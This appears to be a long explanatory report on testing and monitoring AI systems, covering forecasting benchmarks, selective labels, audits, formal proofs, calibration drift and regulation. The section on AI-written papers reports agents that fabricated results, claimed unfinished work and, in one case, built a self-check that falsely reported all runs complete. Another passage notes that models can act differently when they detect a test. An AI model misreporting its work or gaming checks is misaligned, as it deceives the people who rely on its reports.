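Here γ is the difficulty of the questions the forecaster answered and γ̄ is a reference average. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. With the figures Dominus reports from August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6, compared with 76.6 for Cassi.

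Those numbers mean little without the scores a forecaster could get with no effort. Always stating 50% gives an index of about 50. Entrants also see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and Dominus calculates that copying it would give about 70.9. The benchmark's own runs of standard models reached 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the models that had the price would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

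Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. In a separate series of tournaments, professional forecasters were ahead of the bots in all four quarters up to mid-2025, and they still lead individual bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

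The best AI systems are probably about as good as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. Their long-range forecasts are harder to judge because, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out, the questions that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The first ten-year forecasts won't resolve until 2034.

### Selective labels

Waiting doesn't help if some outcomes never appear. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying a loan, and 800 would repay, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Loan officers interview all 1,000 and approve 600, of whom 540 repay (90%). Of the 400 they reject, only 260 would have repaid (65%), but the lender can't know this.

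In the lender's records, borrowers whom the model gave an 80% chance of repaying did so 90% of the time, so the model seems to underestimate repayment by ten points. If the lender raises the estimate to 90%, dismisses the officers and lends to everyone with that score, it will expect 100 defaults in the next 1,000 loans and get 200.

This is called the *selective labels* problem. The measured calibration describes approved applicants, whom the officers chose partly using information the model didn't have. More loans approved in the same way would only confirm the 90%. If the lender had approved people by the model's score alone, say everyone at 70% or above, its records would show the right repayment rate at each approved score, but nothing about people below 70%.

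### Verification bias in diagnosis

Doctors face the same problem when the test that settles a diagnosis is expensive or unpleasant. Suppose an AI system reads scans from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 80 of the 100 patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 without it, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. The hospital biopsies everyone the system flags, but only a tenth of the rest.

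| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

If the hospital counts only the patients with a biopsy, the system seems to catch 80 of 82 cancers (98% sensitivity) and correctly clear 81 of 171 patients without cancer (47% specificity). This makes the system look much better at finding cancer than it is, and much worse at clearing healthy people. A company has the same problem if it checks an AI assistant's answers mainly when customers complain.

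### Random audits and weighting

If the hospital chose the tenth at random, it can repair both figures. Each unflagged patient with a biopsy stands for ten such patients, so the 2 cancers count as 20 and the 81 healthy patients as 810. Sensitivity is then 80/100 and specificity 810/900, which are the true values. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. To estimate the share of cases with some outcome, the formula is

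$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where N is the number of all cases, y is 1 if case i has the outcome and 0 if not, and π is the probability that someone would check that case.

The lender could use the formula by lending to a random tenth of the applicants its officers reject, which is 40 people. About 26 of them would repay. Each of these 40 audited loans counts ten times, so the estimated repayment rate for all applicants is (540 + 260)/1,000 = 80%, and the lender can see that the model needed no correction. The estimate has a margin of about six points, nearly all of it from the audited loans. With only four audited loans, each would count a hundred times and the margin would be close to 20 points.

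The method fails if some cases have no chance of being checked, because no weight can make up for a missing group. It also fails if the checks weren't random. Doctors who order biopsies for unflagged patients usually pick those with worrying symptoms, so multiplying the number of cancers found by ten would overstate how many were missed.

Audits also cost money, since about 14 of the lender's 40 extra loans would go bad. In medicine or criminal justice, a random audit may be unacceptable. A judge can't release dangerous defendants at random to test a risk score. Researchers sometimes use differences between decision-makers instead. If the lender assigns applicants to officers at random and one officer approves far more than another, the extra approvals give some information about people the stricter officer would have rejected.

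### Consistency checks

A tester who has no outcomes can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. If a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass and, asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't, the total is 115%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong by 7.5 points or more. Someone who paid 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the treaty passes, and 45p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, would spend £1.15 and get back £1.

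More complicated questions allow more checks. ForecastBench's original design includes questions about pairs of events. The model must give the probability that both happen, that neither happens, and that each happens without the other. These four probabilities must sum to one, and those for "both" and "only the first" must add up to the probability the model gave the first event on its own. A tester can check both conditions on the day of the forecast, even if the events are ten years away.

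Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing one is of error. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A model that gives it 90% and its negation 10% is consistent but badly wrong, while a model that gives 12% and 93% is inconsistent but close to the truth on both. A developer can also make any model's two probabilities sum to 100% by computing the second from the first. Agreement between several models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because models often share the same errors.

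### Planted tasks

Testers can also mix in tasks whose answers they already know. Suppose an AI system looks for errors in 10,000 invoices and the company secretly adds 50 errors of its own. The system finds 40 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%. If it also finds 120 real errors, the invoices probably contain about 120/0.8 = 150 real errors, and it has missed about 30.

This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the company plants wrong totals, but most of the real errors are plausible invoices for goods that never arrived, the system might find only 40% of the real errors. There would then be 300 real errors, of which it would have missed 180. Planted tasks also lose their value if the system can recognise them, since some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

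Planting works even for tasks the testers couldn't do, if they can build the problem from its answer. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them. A scientist can simulate data from a known law, add noise and see whether the system finds the law. Success on simulated data doesn't guarantee success on real data, where the law may be of a kind nobody thought to simulate.

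### Formal proof

Some mathematical results need no reference answer, because a computer can check the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check each step against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its definitions, even if no person can understand the proof. People still have to decide whether the formal theorem states what they meant to prove.

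Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be noticed because no proof of the statement would pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof can be valid. For example, a valid proof might show that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but this is also true of a program that always returns an empty list.

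OpenAI's Yang–Mills result at first had a fault of this second kind. In October 2026, the company announced a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. It gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who kept it private while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which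 no proof checker could have detected.

Understanding what a formal theorem states can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Formal code may also not state a paper's main theorem, as is the case for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

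### AI-written papers and the records behind them

Most research can't be turned into a formal proof, so people judge it by reading the paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can trust papers written by AI. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 and had to submit their code and experiment logs with each paper.

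Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety didn't match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had never completed. Many had more than one of these defects. Only one submission was both honest and complete, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke a single condition. Relaxing this rule makes little difference, since 104 papers would still fail if meeting 90% of the conditions were enough to pass. A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, and had the best results of any agent, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. It may have been lenient with its own work. But many of the conditions are factual, such as whether a number in the paper appears in the logs, and these leave less room for preference than a judgement of quality. *Beyond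 fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, reports that the judge also had to justify each verdict in writing and point to evidence.

Readers can't detect the most common defects from the paper alone, because a table of false results can look normal and a description of an experiment that never took place can be clear and sensible. The study doesn't measure how many defects such readers would miss, since its judge always had the code and logs. It does show that a polished paper from these agents was poor evidence of sound work.

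Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them off the list that started the runs. It then wrote a program that used the same list to check that everything was finished, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the four experiments had not been run.

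Reviewers therefore need the records as well as the paper. Under the review standard in *FARS* (2026), a report on an automated research system that produced 166 papers, reviewers should compare each paper with its code, experiment logs and raw output. These records are often incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' study, some files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. An agent could also write a misleading log, so it is safer for the computer system that runs the experiments to record them automatically, in files the agent can't edit.

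## Keeping a system calibrated when conditions change

A test shows how a system performed at the time, on the cases tested. Laboratories recalibrate their instruments periodically because instruments drift. An AI model's weights don't drift, but the world changes, and so do the settings its owner runs it with. After either kind of change, answers the model gives with 80% confidence may no longer be right 80% of the time, even if they were last year.

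### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What stays the same | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Customers ask more questions in Swahili | How often the model is right in each language | Reweight the old data |
| The base rate | An outbreak of an infection | What infected and uninfected patients look like | Adjust the odds |
| The relation between case and outcome | Fraudsters switch to purchases that used to be safe | Perhaps nothing useful | Collect new outcomes |
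| The system | The company installs a new version of the model | The questions and their right answers | Test again |

Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases *covariate shift*, a change in the base rate *label shift*, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes *concept drift*.

A change in the mix of cases can spoil calibration even if the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case. In the earlier example, a model gave 80% confidence to 600 answers, half in English (95% right) and half in Swahili (65% right). If Swahili's share of these answers rises from 50% to 80%, only 71% of them will be right. The company can calculate this from its old data by counting each Swahili answer 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each English one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The same weights can repair conformal ranges. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution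 Shift*, point out that this works only if the relation between case and outcome hasn't changed and the weights are accurate. If the company had already corrected the confidence for each language separately, to 95% and 65%, it wouldn't need to adjust for the new mix.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has an infection, and is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have it. Of 1,800 patients, 180 are infected and 1,620 aren't. The model gives a 50% chance of infection to 90 of the infected patients and 90 of the others, which is half of the infected and one in eighteen of the rest.

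Then an outbreak raises the base rate to 30%, and the next 1,800 patients include 540 with the infection and 1,260 without it. If infected and uninfected patients look the same as before, the model will again give a 50% chance of infection to half of the infected patients (270) and one in eighteen of the rest (70). Of these 340 patients, 79% are infected, so their predicted chance should be 79% instead of 50%.

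The general formula multiplies the odds by the change in the base-rate odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here p is the model's probability, p′ is the adjusted one, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. The odds of infection rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. A probability of 50% has odds of 1, which become 3.86, a probability of 79%. By the same formula, 10% becomes 30% and 90% becomes 97%.

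The hospital can sometimes estimate the new base rate before any test results arrive. Suppose it flags patients above some cut-off, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 17% of patients. If it now flags 31%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a base rate of (0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 30%.

Both calculations assume that infected and uninfected patients each look as they did before. A new strain with milder symptoms would break this assumption, and so would a change in the mix of cases. If the base rate rose because the hospital took in residents of a care home where the infection is common, a patient with a given age, history and set of symptoms might be as likely to be infected as before. The 50% estimate would then still be right, and changing it to 79% would introduce an error of 29 percentage points.

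The base rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened, but a few test results are. Of 50 patients given a 50% probability of infection, about 25 will be infected if only the mix of patients has changed, and about 40 if the formula applies. Random variation would rarely change either number by more than seven.

No such formula exists for a change in the relation between case and outcome. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its cases an 80% probability and the other half 20%. The relation then reverses, and the outcome occurs in 20% of the cases rated 80% and in 80% of those rated 20%. The cases look the same and the base rate is still 50%, so any check that doesn't use the new outcomes will miss the change. Old data can't help either, because they record the old relation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a manual for engineers who build fast classifiers,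 still lists calibration under distribution shift among the open challenges.

### Changes in the system

Owners often change AI systems by installing new versions, rewriting the instructions, adding a search tool or storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Any of these changes can affect the system's confidence, its answers or both. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how large an effect the prompt alone can have.

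More training can also harm calibration while accuracy improves. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and a language model, Llama3-8B, during training or fine-tuning. In all three, calibration error reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. One classifier was best calibrated after 60 of its 200 passes through the training data. They studied single training runs rather than successive product releases, but a developer who compares two versions only on accuracy could easily miss a similar rise in calibration error.

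A change in settings alone can undo the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which relies on new scores coming from the same process as the calibration scores. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested this by keeping the questions and the trained model fixed while varying the numerical precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per number) and the sampling temperature, which divides the logits just as temperature scaling does.

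In the temperature-scaling example, the three options have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. A calibrated rule that reports every option with a probability of at least 7% reports all three. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2%, so the rule drops the third option and misses the right answer whenever that option is correct.

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small open models on four benchmarks with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer when the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5.

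| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same settings | Average over 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which involves commands for a phone, the average stayed within a few points of the target.

The MMLU-Pro figures come from the most vulnerable case, a temperature of 0.5, which was the lowest tested. At 4 bits, coverage with mismatched settings averaged 84.2% across all four temperatures. These averages also don't isolate the harm from lower precision, because most of the mismatched settings differed in temperature too. The damage was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, the worst mismatch left one model with 22% coverage and another with 89%, averaged over the four temperatures.

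The simplest remedy is to calibrate again whenever a setting changes. If the owner can't tell which settings will apply, they can calibrate under each one and use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that this keeps the guarantee for all of those settings but makes the prediction sets larger. They also want researchers who publish tests of conformal methods to state the settings and report what happens when they change.

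### Facts that go out of date

A model's correct answers can become wrong when the facts change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 2% of the facts on some topic change every month, and a model without a search tool was 95% right, and 95% confident, when its training ended. A year later, about 78% of the facts still hold, so the model is right about 75% of the time, probably with the same confidence. An answer key from the time of training would not show the decline, because its answers are equally out of date.

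Before the 2024 British election, the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* found that a chatbot gave £7,500 as a threshold for donations to parties, months after the figure had risen to £11,180. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reported that a year later, chatbots still struggled to keep up with changes in European leaders and the new pope.

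Testers have to repeat their questions over time to catch such errors. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and that none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

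Asking a chatbot the same questions every day is a good way to find inconsistency and to see how soon its answers reflect a change, but a poor way to estimate its overall error rate. The roughly 1,540 answers each chatbot gives over 70 days cover only 22 questions, which the testers chose.

Out-of-date answers matter most when people act on them immediately. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

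Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public chatbot. The objection is reasonable, since experts who tested election answers through developer interfaces in 2024 acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers don't always match those of the public chatbots. However, the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web, so missing safeguards probably don't explain most of Claude's errors. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, in which case October's figure no longer describes Copilot.

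### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a medical warning is meant to change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 60 of them would develop it without extra treatment. Doctors respond by treating all 100 early and prevent two thirds of the cases, so only 20 patients develop sepsis. The model's probabilities were right for patients who get no extra treatment, but judged against the recorded outcomes, it appears to have overstated the risk by 40 percentage points and given 80 false alarms. Of those 80 patients, 40 would have developed sepsis without the early treatment.

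Harmful predictions can confirm themselves. Suppose a model predicts that 70 of 100 cancer patients will die within a year despite treatment. Their doctors decide that treatment isn't worth the side effects, and 90 die. The model now looks too optimistic. If it gives low risks to other patients, who are treated and mostly survive, it will also seem better at separating the two groups than before.

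In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically and prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed the outcomes. If 60% of patients given a 60% risk still develop sepsis, the doctors' response to the warning made no difference to that group on average. Good calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign that a warning system isn't helping.

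### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

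The model's AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Set to alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had already noticed many of the patients it caught. Of all 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient hadn't received antibiotics in time.

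The hospital, its patients and its way of measuring sepsis all differed from those in Epic's own tests, and the study doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. For a hospital deciding whether to switch the alerts on, the causes matter less than the fact that Epic's figures didn't predict how well the model would perform in Michigan.

The pandemic then brought in patients with Covid-19, which produces many of the signs of sepsis, such as fever and fast breathing. In 24 American hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the time of the hospitals' first Covid cases, as Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

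In October 2022 the health-news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Relying on antibiotic orders was a weakness because doctors place them when they already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem in the original model. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over patients' whole stays, 0.62 before they met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

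### Adaptive conformal prediction

When outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, a system can adjust itself continuously. Gibbs and Candès devised a version of conformal prediction that does this with one number, α_t, which takes the place of the fixed error target:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

α is the long-run target, err_t is 1 if the latest range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t from 10% to 9.55%. In the blood-pressure example, the next range would use the 905th smallest score instead of the 900th, making it slightly wider. A hit raises α_t by only 0.05 percentage points.

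The long-run guarantee holds for any data. If α_t falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 100%, the range is empty and must miss, so α_t falls again. This keeps α_t roughly between zero and 100%. One miss lowers α_t as much as nine hits raise it, so it can stay within those limits indefinitely only if about one range in ten misses. The total number of misses is never more than 181 away from a tenth of the cases. The miss rate could therefore be off by about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases, but by less than two after 10,000.

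Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of share prices. Fixed ranges failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges' coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance would explain. Larger steps adapt faster but make the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. Their later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to shifts of unknown and changing size and has bounds on coverage over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how past errors enter the ranges but keeps the same update rule, which preserves the long-run guarantee.

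The guarantee covers only the average over time, so a useless method could achieve 90% by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth. Strict control of the average also does harm, even when conditions haven't changed. Over a million cases, ideal 90% ranges would miss 100,000 times, give or take about 300 by chance, but the adaptive method must stay within 181 of 100,000. After an unlucky run of misses, it therefore has to widen ranges that were already right.

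Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that every method's coverage becomes less stable if the permitted error in average coverage shrinks faster than chance error, which is proportional to 1/√T over T cases. If the permitted error shrinks no faster than that, a method can meet the limit on any data and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction when nothing is changing. Their own method uses ordinary split conformal ranges and intervenes only when the count of misses is about to cross the limit.

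### A monitoring procedure

Most systems don't receive an outcome after every prediction, so their owners have to collect some. Some regulators require monitoring of this kind. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Log each output with its stated probability, the version of the model, the prompt and the settings. Log what people did in response, too.
2. Choose a random sample for labelling in each important group, such as each language, and have people label it without seeing the stated probabilities. Outcomes that arrive by themselves aren't a substitute if they come only from cases that somebody acted on, because of the selective-labels problem.
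3. In each group, compare the number of outputs that were right with the number that the probabilities implied. For 200 answers at 80%, the model should get 160 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 5.7.
4. Set a trigger in advance. With four groups and monthly checks, a trigger at two standard deviations would give about two false alarms a year even if the system stayed calibrated, while three would give one every eight years or so. Any change to the model, prompt or settings should also trigger a check, before users see the new version.
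5. Find out what changed and choose the correction to match. Adjust the odds for a new base rate, reweight for a new mix of cases, and fit a new correction on fresh labels for anything else. If the model has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, the owner has to retrain or replace it.
6. Test the corrected probabilities on labels that played no part in the correction, again by group. Until they pass, send more outputs to human reviewers or go back to the previous version.

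A trigger of three standard deviations means 143 or fewer right answers out of 200. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the first monthly check has about a 70% chance of detecting it, compared with only about 14% for a fall to 75%. Slow declines are easier to detect over longer periods. If the owner pools six months of labels and applies the same three-standard-deviation trigger to all 1,200, the chance of detecting a five-point fall is about 90%.

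When labels are slow or expensive to get, the owner can refit the label-free method of Zollo and colleagues as soon as the system changes. The method's guarantee requires the pairs of answers to come from the same kind of questions the system handles in use, so the owner has to draw new pairs. Even with new pairs, the method would miss an update that makes the model more consistent in its mistakes.

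### Recalibrating on outcomes the system has influenced

The same procedure can do harm if the system's predictions affect the outcomes. In the sepsis example, 20% of patients with a stated risk of 60% became ill. A monitoring team that relies on recorded outcomes will lower the stated risk to 20%. If doctors treat patients early only when the stated risk is above 50%, they will stop doing so for these patients, and 60 in every 100 will develop sepsis. At its next check, the team will find that 20% is far too low and change it back to 60%. Adaptive conformal prediction has the same problem, because it also responds to recorded outcomes.

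In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a real case of a model learning from treated patients. The model was trained on records of people with pneumonia, and it gave those with asthma a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals considered them highly vulnerable and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have sent away the patients who most needed that care.

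The record of what people did, from the first step of the procedure, shows such cases. A hospital can then ask how many patients become ill with early treatment and how many become ill without it. Comparing treated with untreated patients doesn't answer either question reliably, because doctors treat those who look worse. The hospital can get a better answer by hiding the alert for a random tenth of patients, whose doctors otherwise care for them as usual. Those patients' outcomes show whether the probabilities are right without an alert, and comparing their outcomes with other patients' shows how much good the alerts do. A hospital can justify this while nobody knows whether the alerts help, or for patients close to the alert threshold. Once there is clear evidence that the alerts save lives, it can't ethically hide them, and has to rely on older data or on comparisons between hospitals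 that adopted the system at different times.

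## What standards and regulators ask for

Few rules require anyone to monitor an AI system as closely as the six-step procedure does. In the United States, NIST's advice on testing language models is voluntary. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define terms and methods, which bind a company only if a contract or law refers to them. The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) impose duties, but mainly for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and medicine. None of these sets a general minimum accuracy for AI systems.

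### NIST's AI 800 series

NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft is meant for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

In its draft best practices, NIST advises testers to first write down what they want to measure, how people will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it. For example, an insurer that wants a model to answer questions about its policies would note that a general reading test is a proxy. When running the test, testers should think hard before giving the model internet access, because it may look up the answers. They should then report a confidence interval or standard error and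 avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers (summarised in Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

NIST's draft AI 800-2 doesn't ask testers to compare a model's stated confidence with its results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends adding this comparison, along with repeated runs and reworded instructions. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability, which they defined to include calibration and consistency, barely improved.

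They also found that wrong answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. If an agent is 95% confident in a correct answer that the key marks as wrong, its Brier penalty is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

NIST AI 800-3, a technical report on statistics published in February 2026, recommends that testers say whether a score describes only the benchmark's own questions or the wider population of similar ones, and that they state the assumptions behind their analysis. The report demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model. Like item response theory, this method estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, and it treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. In tests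 with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population than simple averaging did, but it relies on more assumptions.

The method can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so their mistakes were easier to predict.

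*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and on workshops with experts from government, companies and universities. Participants complained that they lacked good reference data, agreed baselines and agreed thresholds for when a change in performance should trigger a review. The report sets no requirements, so a system's owner still has to choose the review threshold.

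NIST is still adding to its guidance. In August 2026, it announced TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework that organisations can adapt to test AI in their own setting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses "SI" where the earlier documents use "AI", announces a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a system improves what people can do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

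### ISO/IEC standards

The technical specification TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) describes how to measure the performance of classifiers. A draft standard that will replace it also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. ISO/IEC registered the draft in May 2026 for national standards bodies to comment and vote on (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A specification like this helps two companies calculate a figure in the same way, but it doesn't set how high the figure should be. A company can follow the measurement method correctly whether its system finds 60% of cancers or 95%.

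ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that people may want from an AI system, such as robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene. It adapts a general software standard, but changes the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*). Organisations can compare their stated requirements with the list to see whether anything is missing (ISO/IEC, 2023). A hospital buying a diagnostic system could use it to check that the contract covers robustness, but would have to decide for itself how much accuracy it is willing to lose on blurred scans. A companion specification (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on evaluating AI systems, and a second edition of 25059 is in draft.

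### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifetime. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

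The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a metric. One provider of a CV-screening tool could declare 82% agreement with experienced recruiters and another an AUROC of 0.88, and an employer couldn't compare the two. Article 15 therefore requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Common benchmarks and methods could bring AI testing closer to the traceability of properly documented weight measurements, but so far the Act only calls for them to be developed.

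Article 9 also requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 10 requires test data to be as free of errors as possible, but providers needn't estimate how many errors remain. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

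Once a system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. Systems that keep learning also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the provider changes a system substantially, it must repeat the assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, unless it described the change in the documents for the first assessment.

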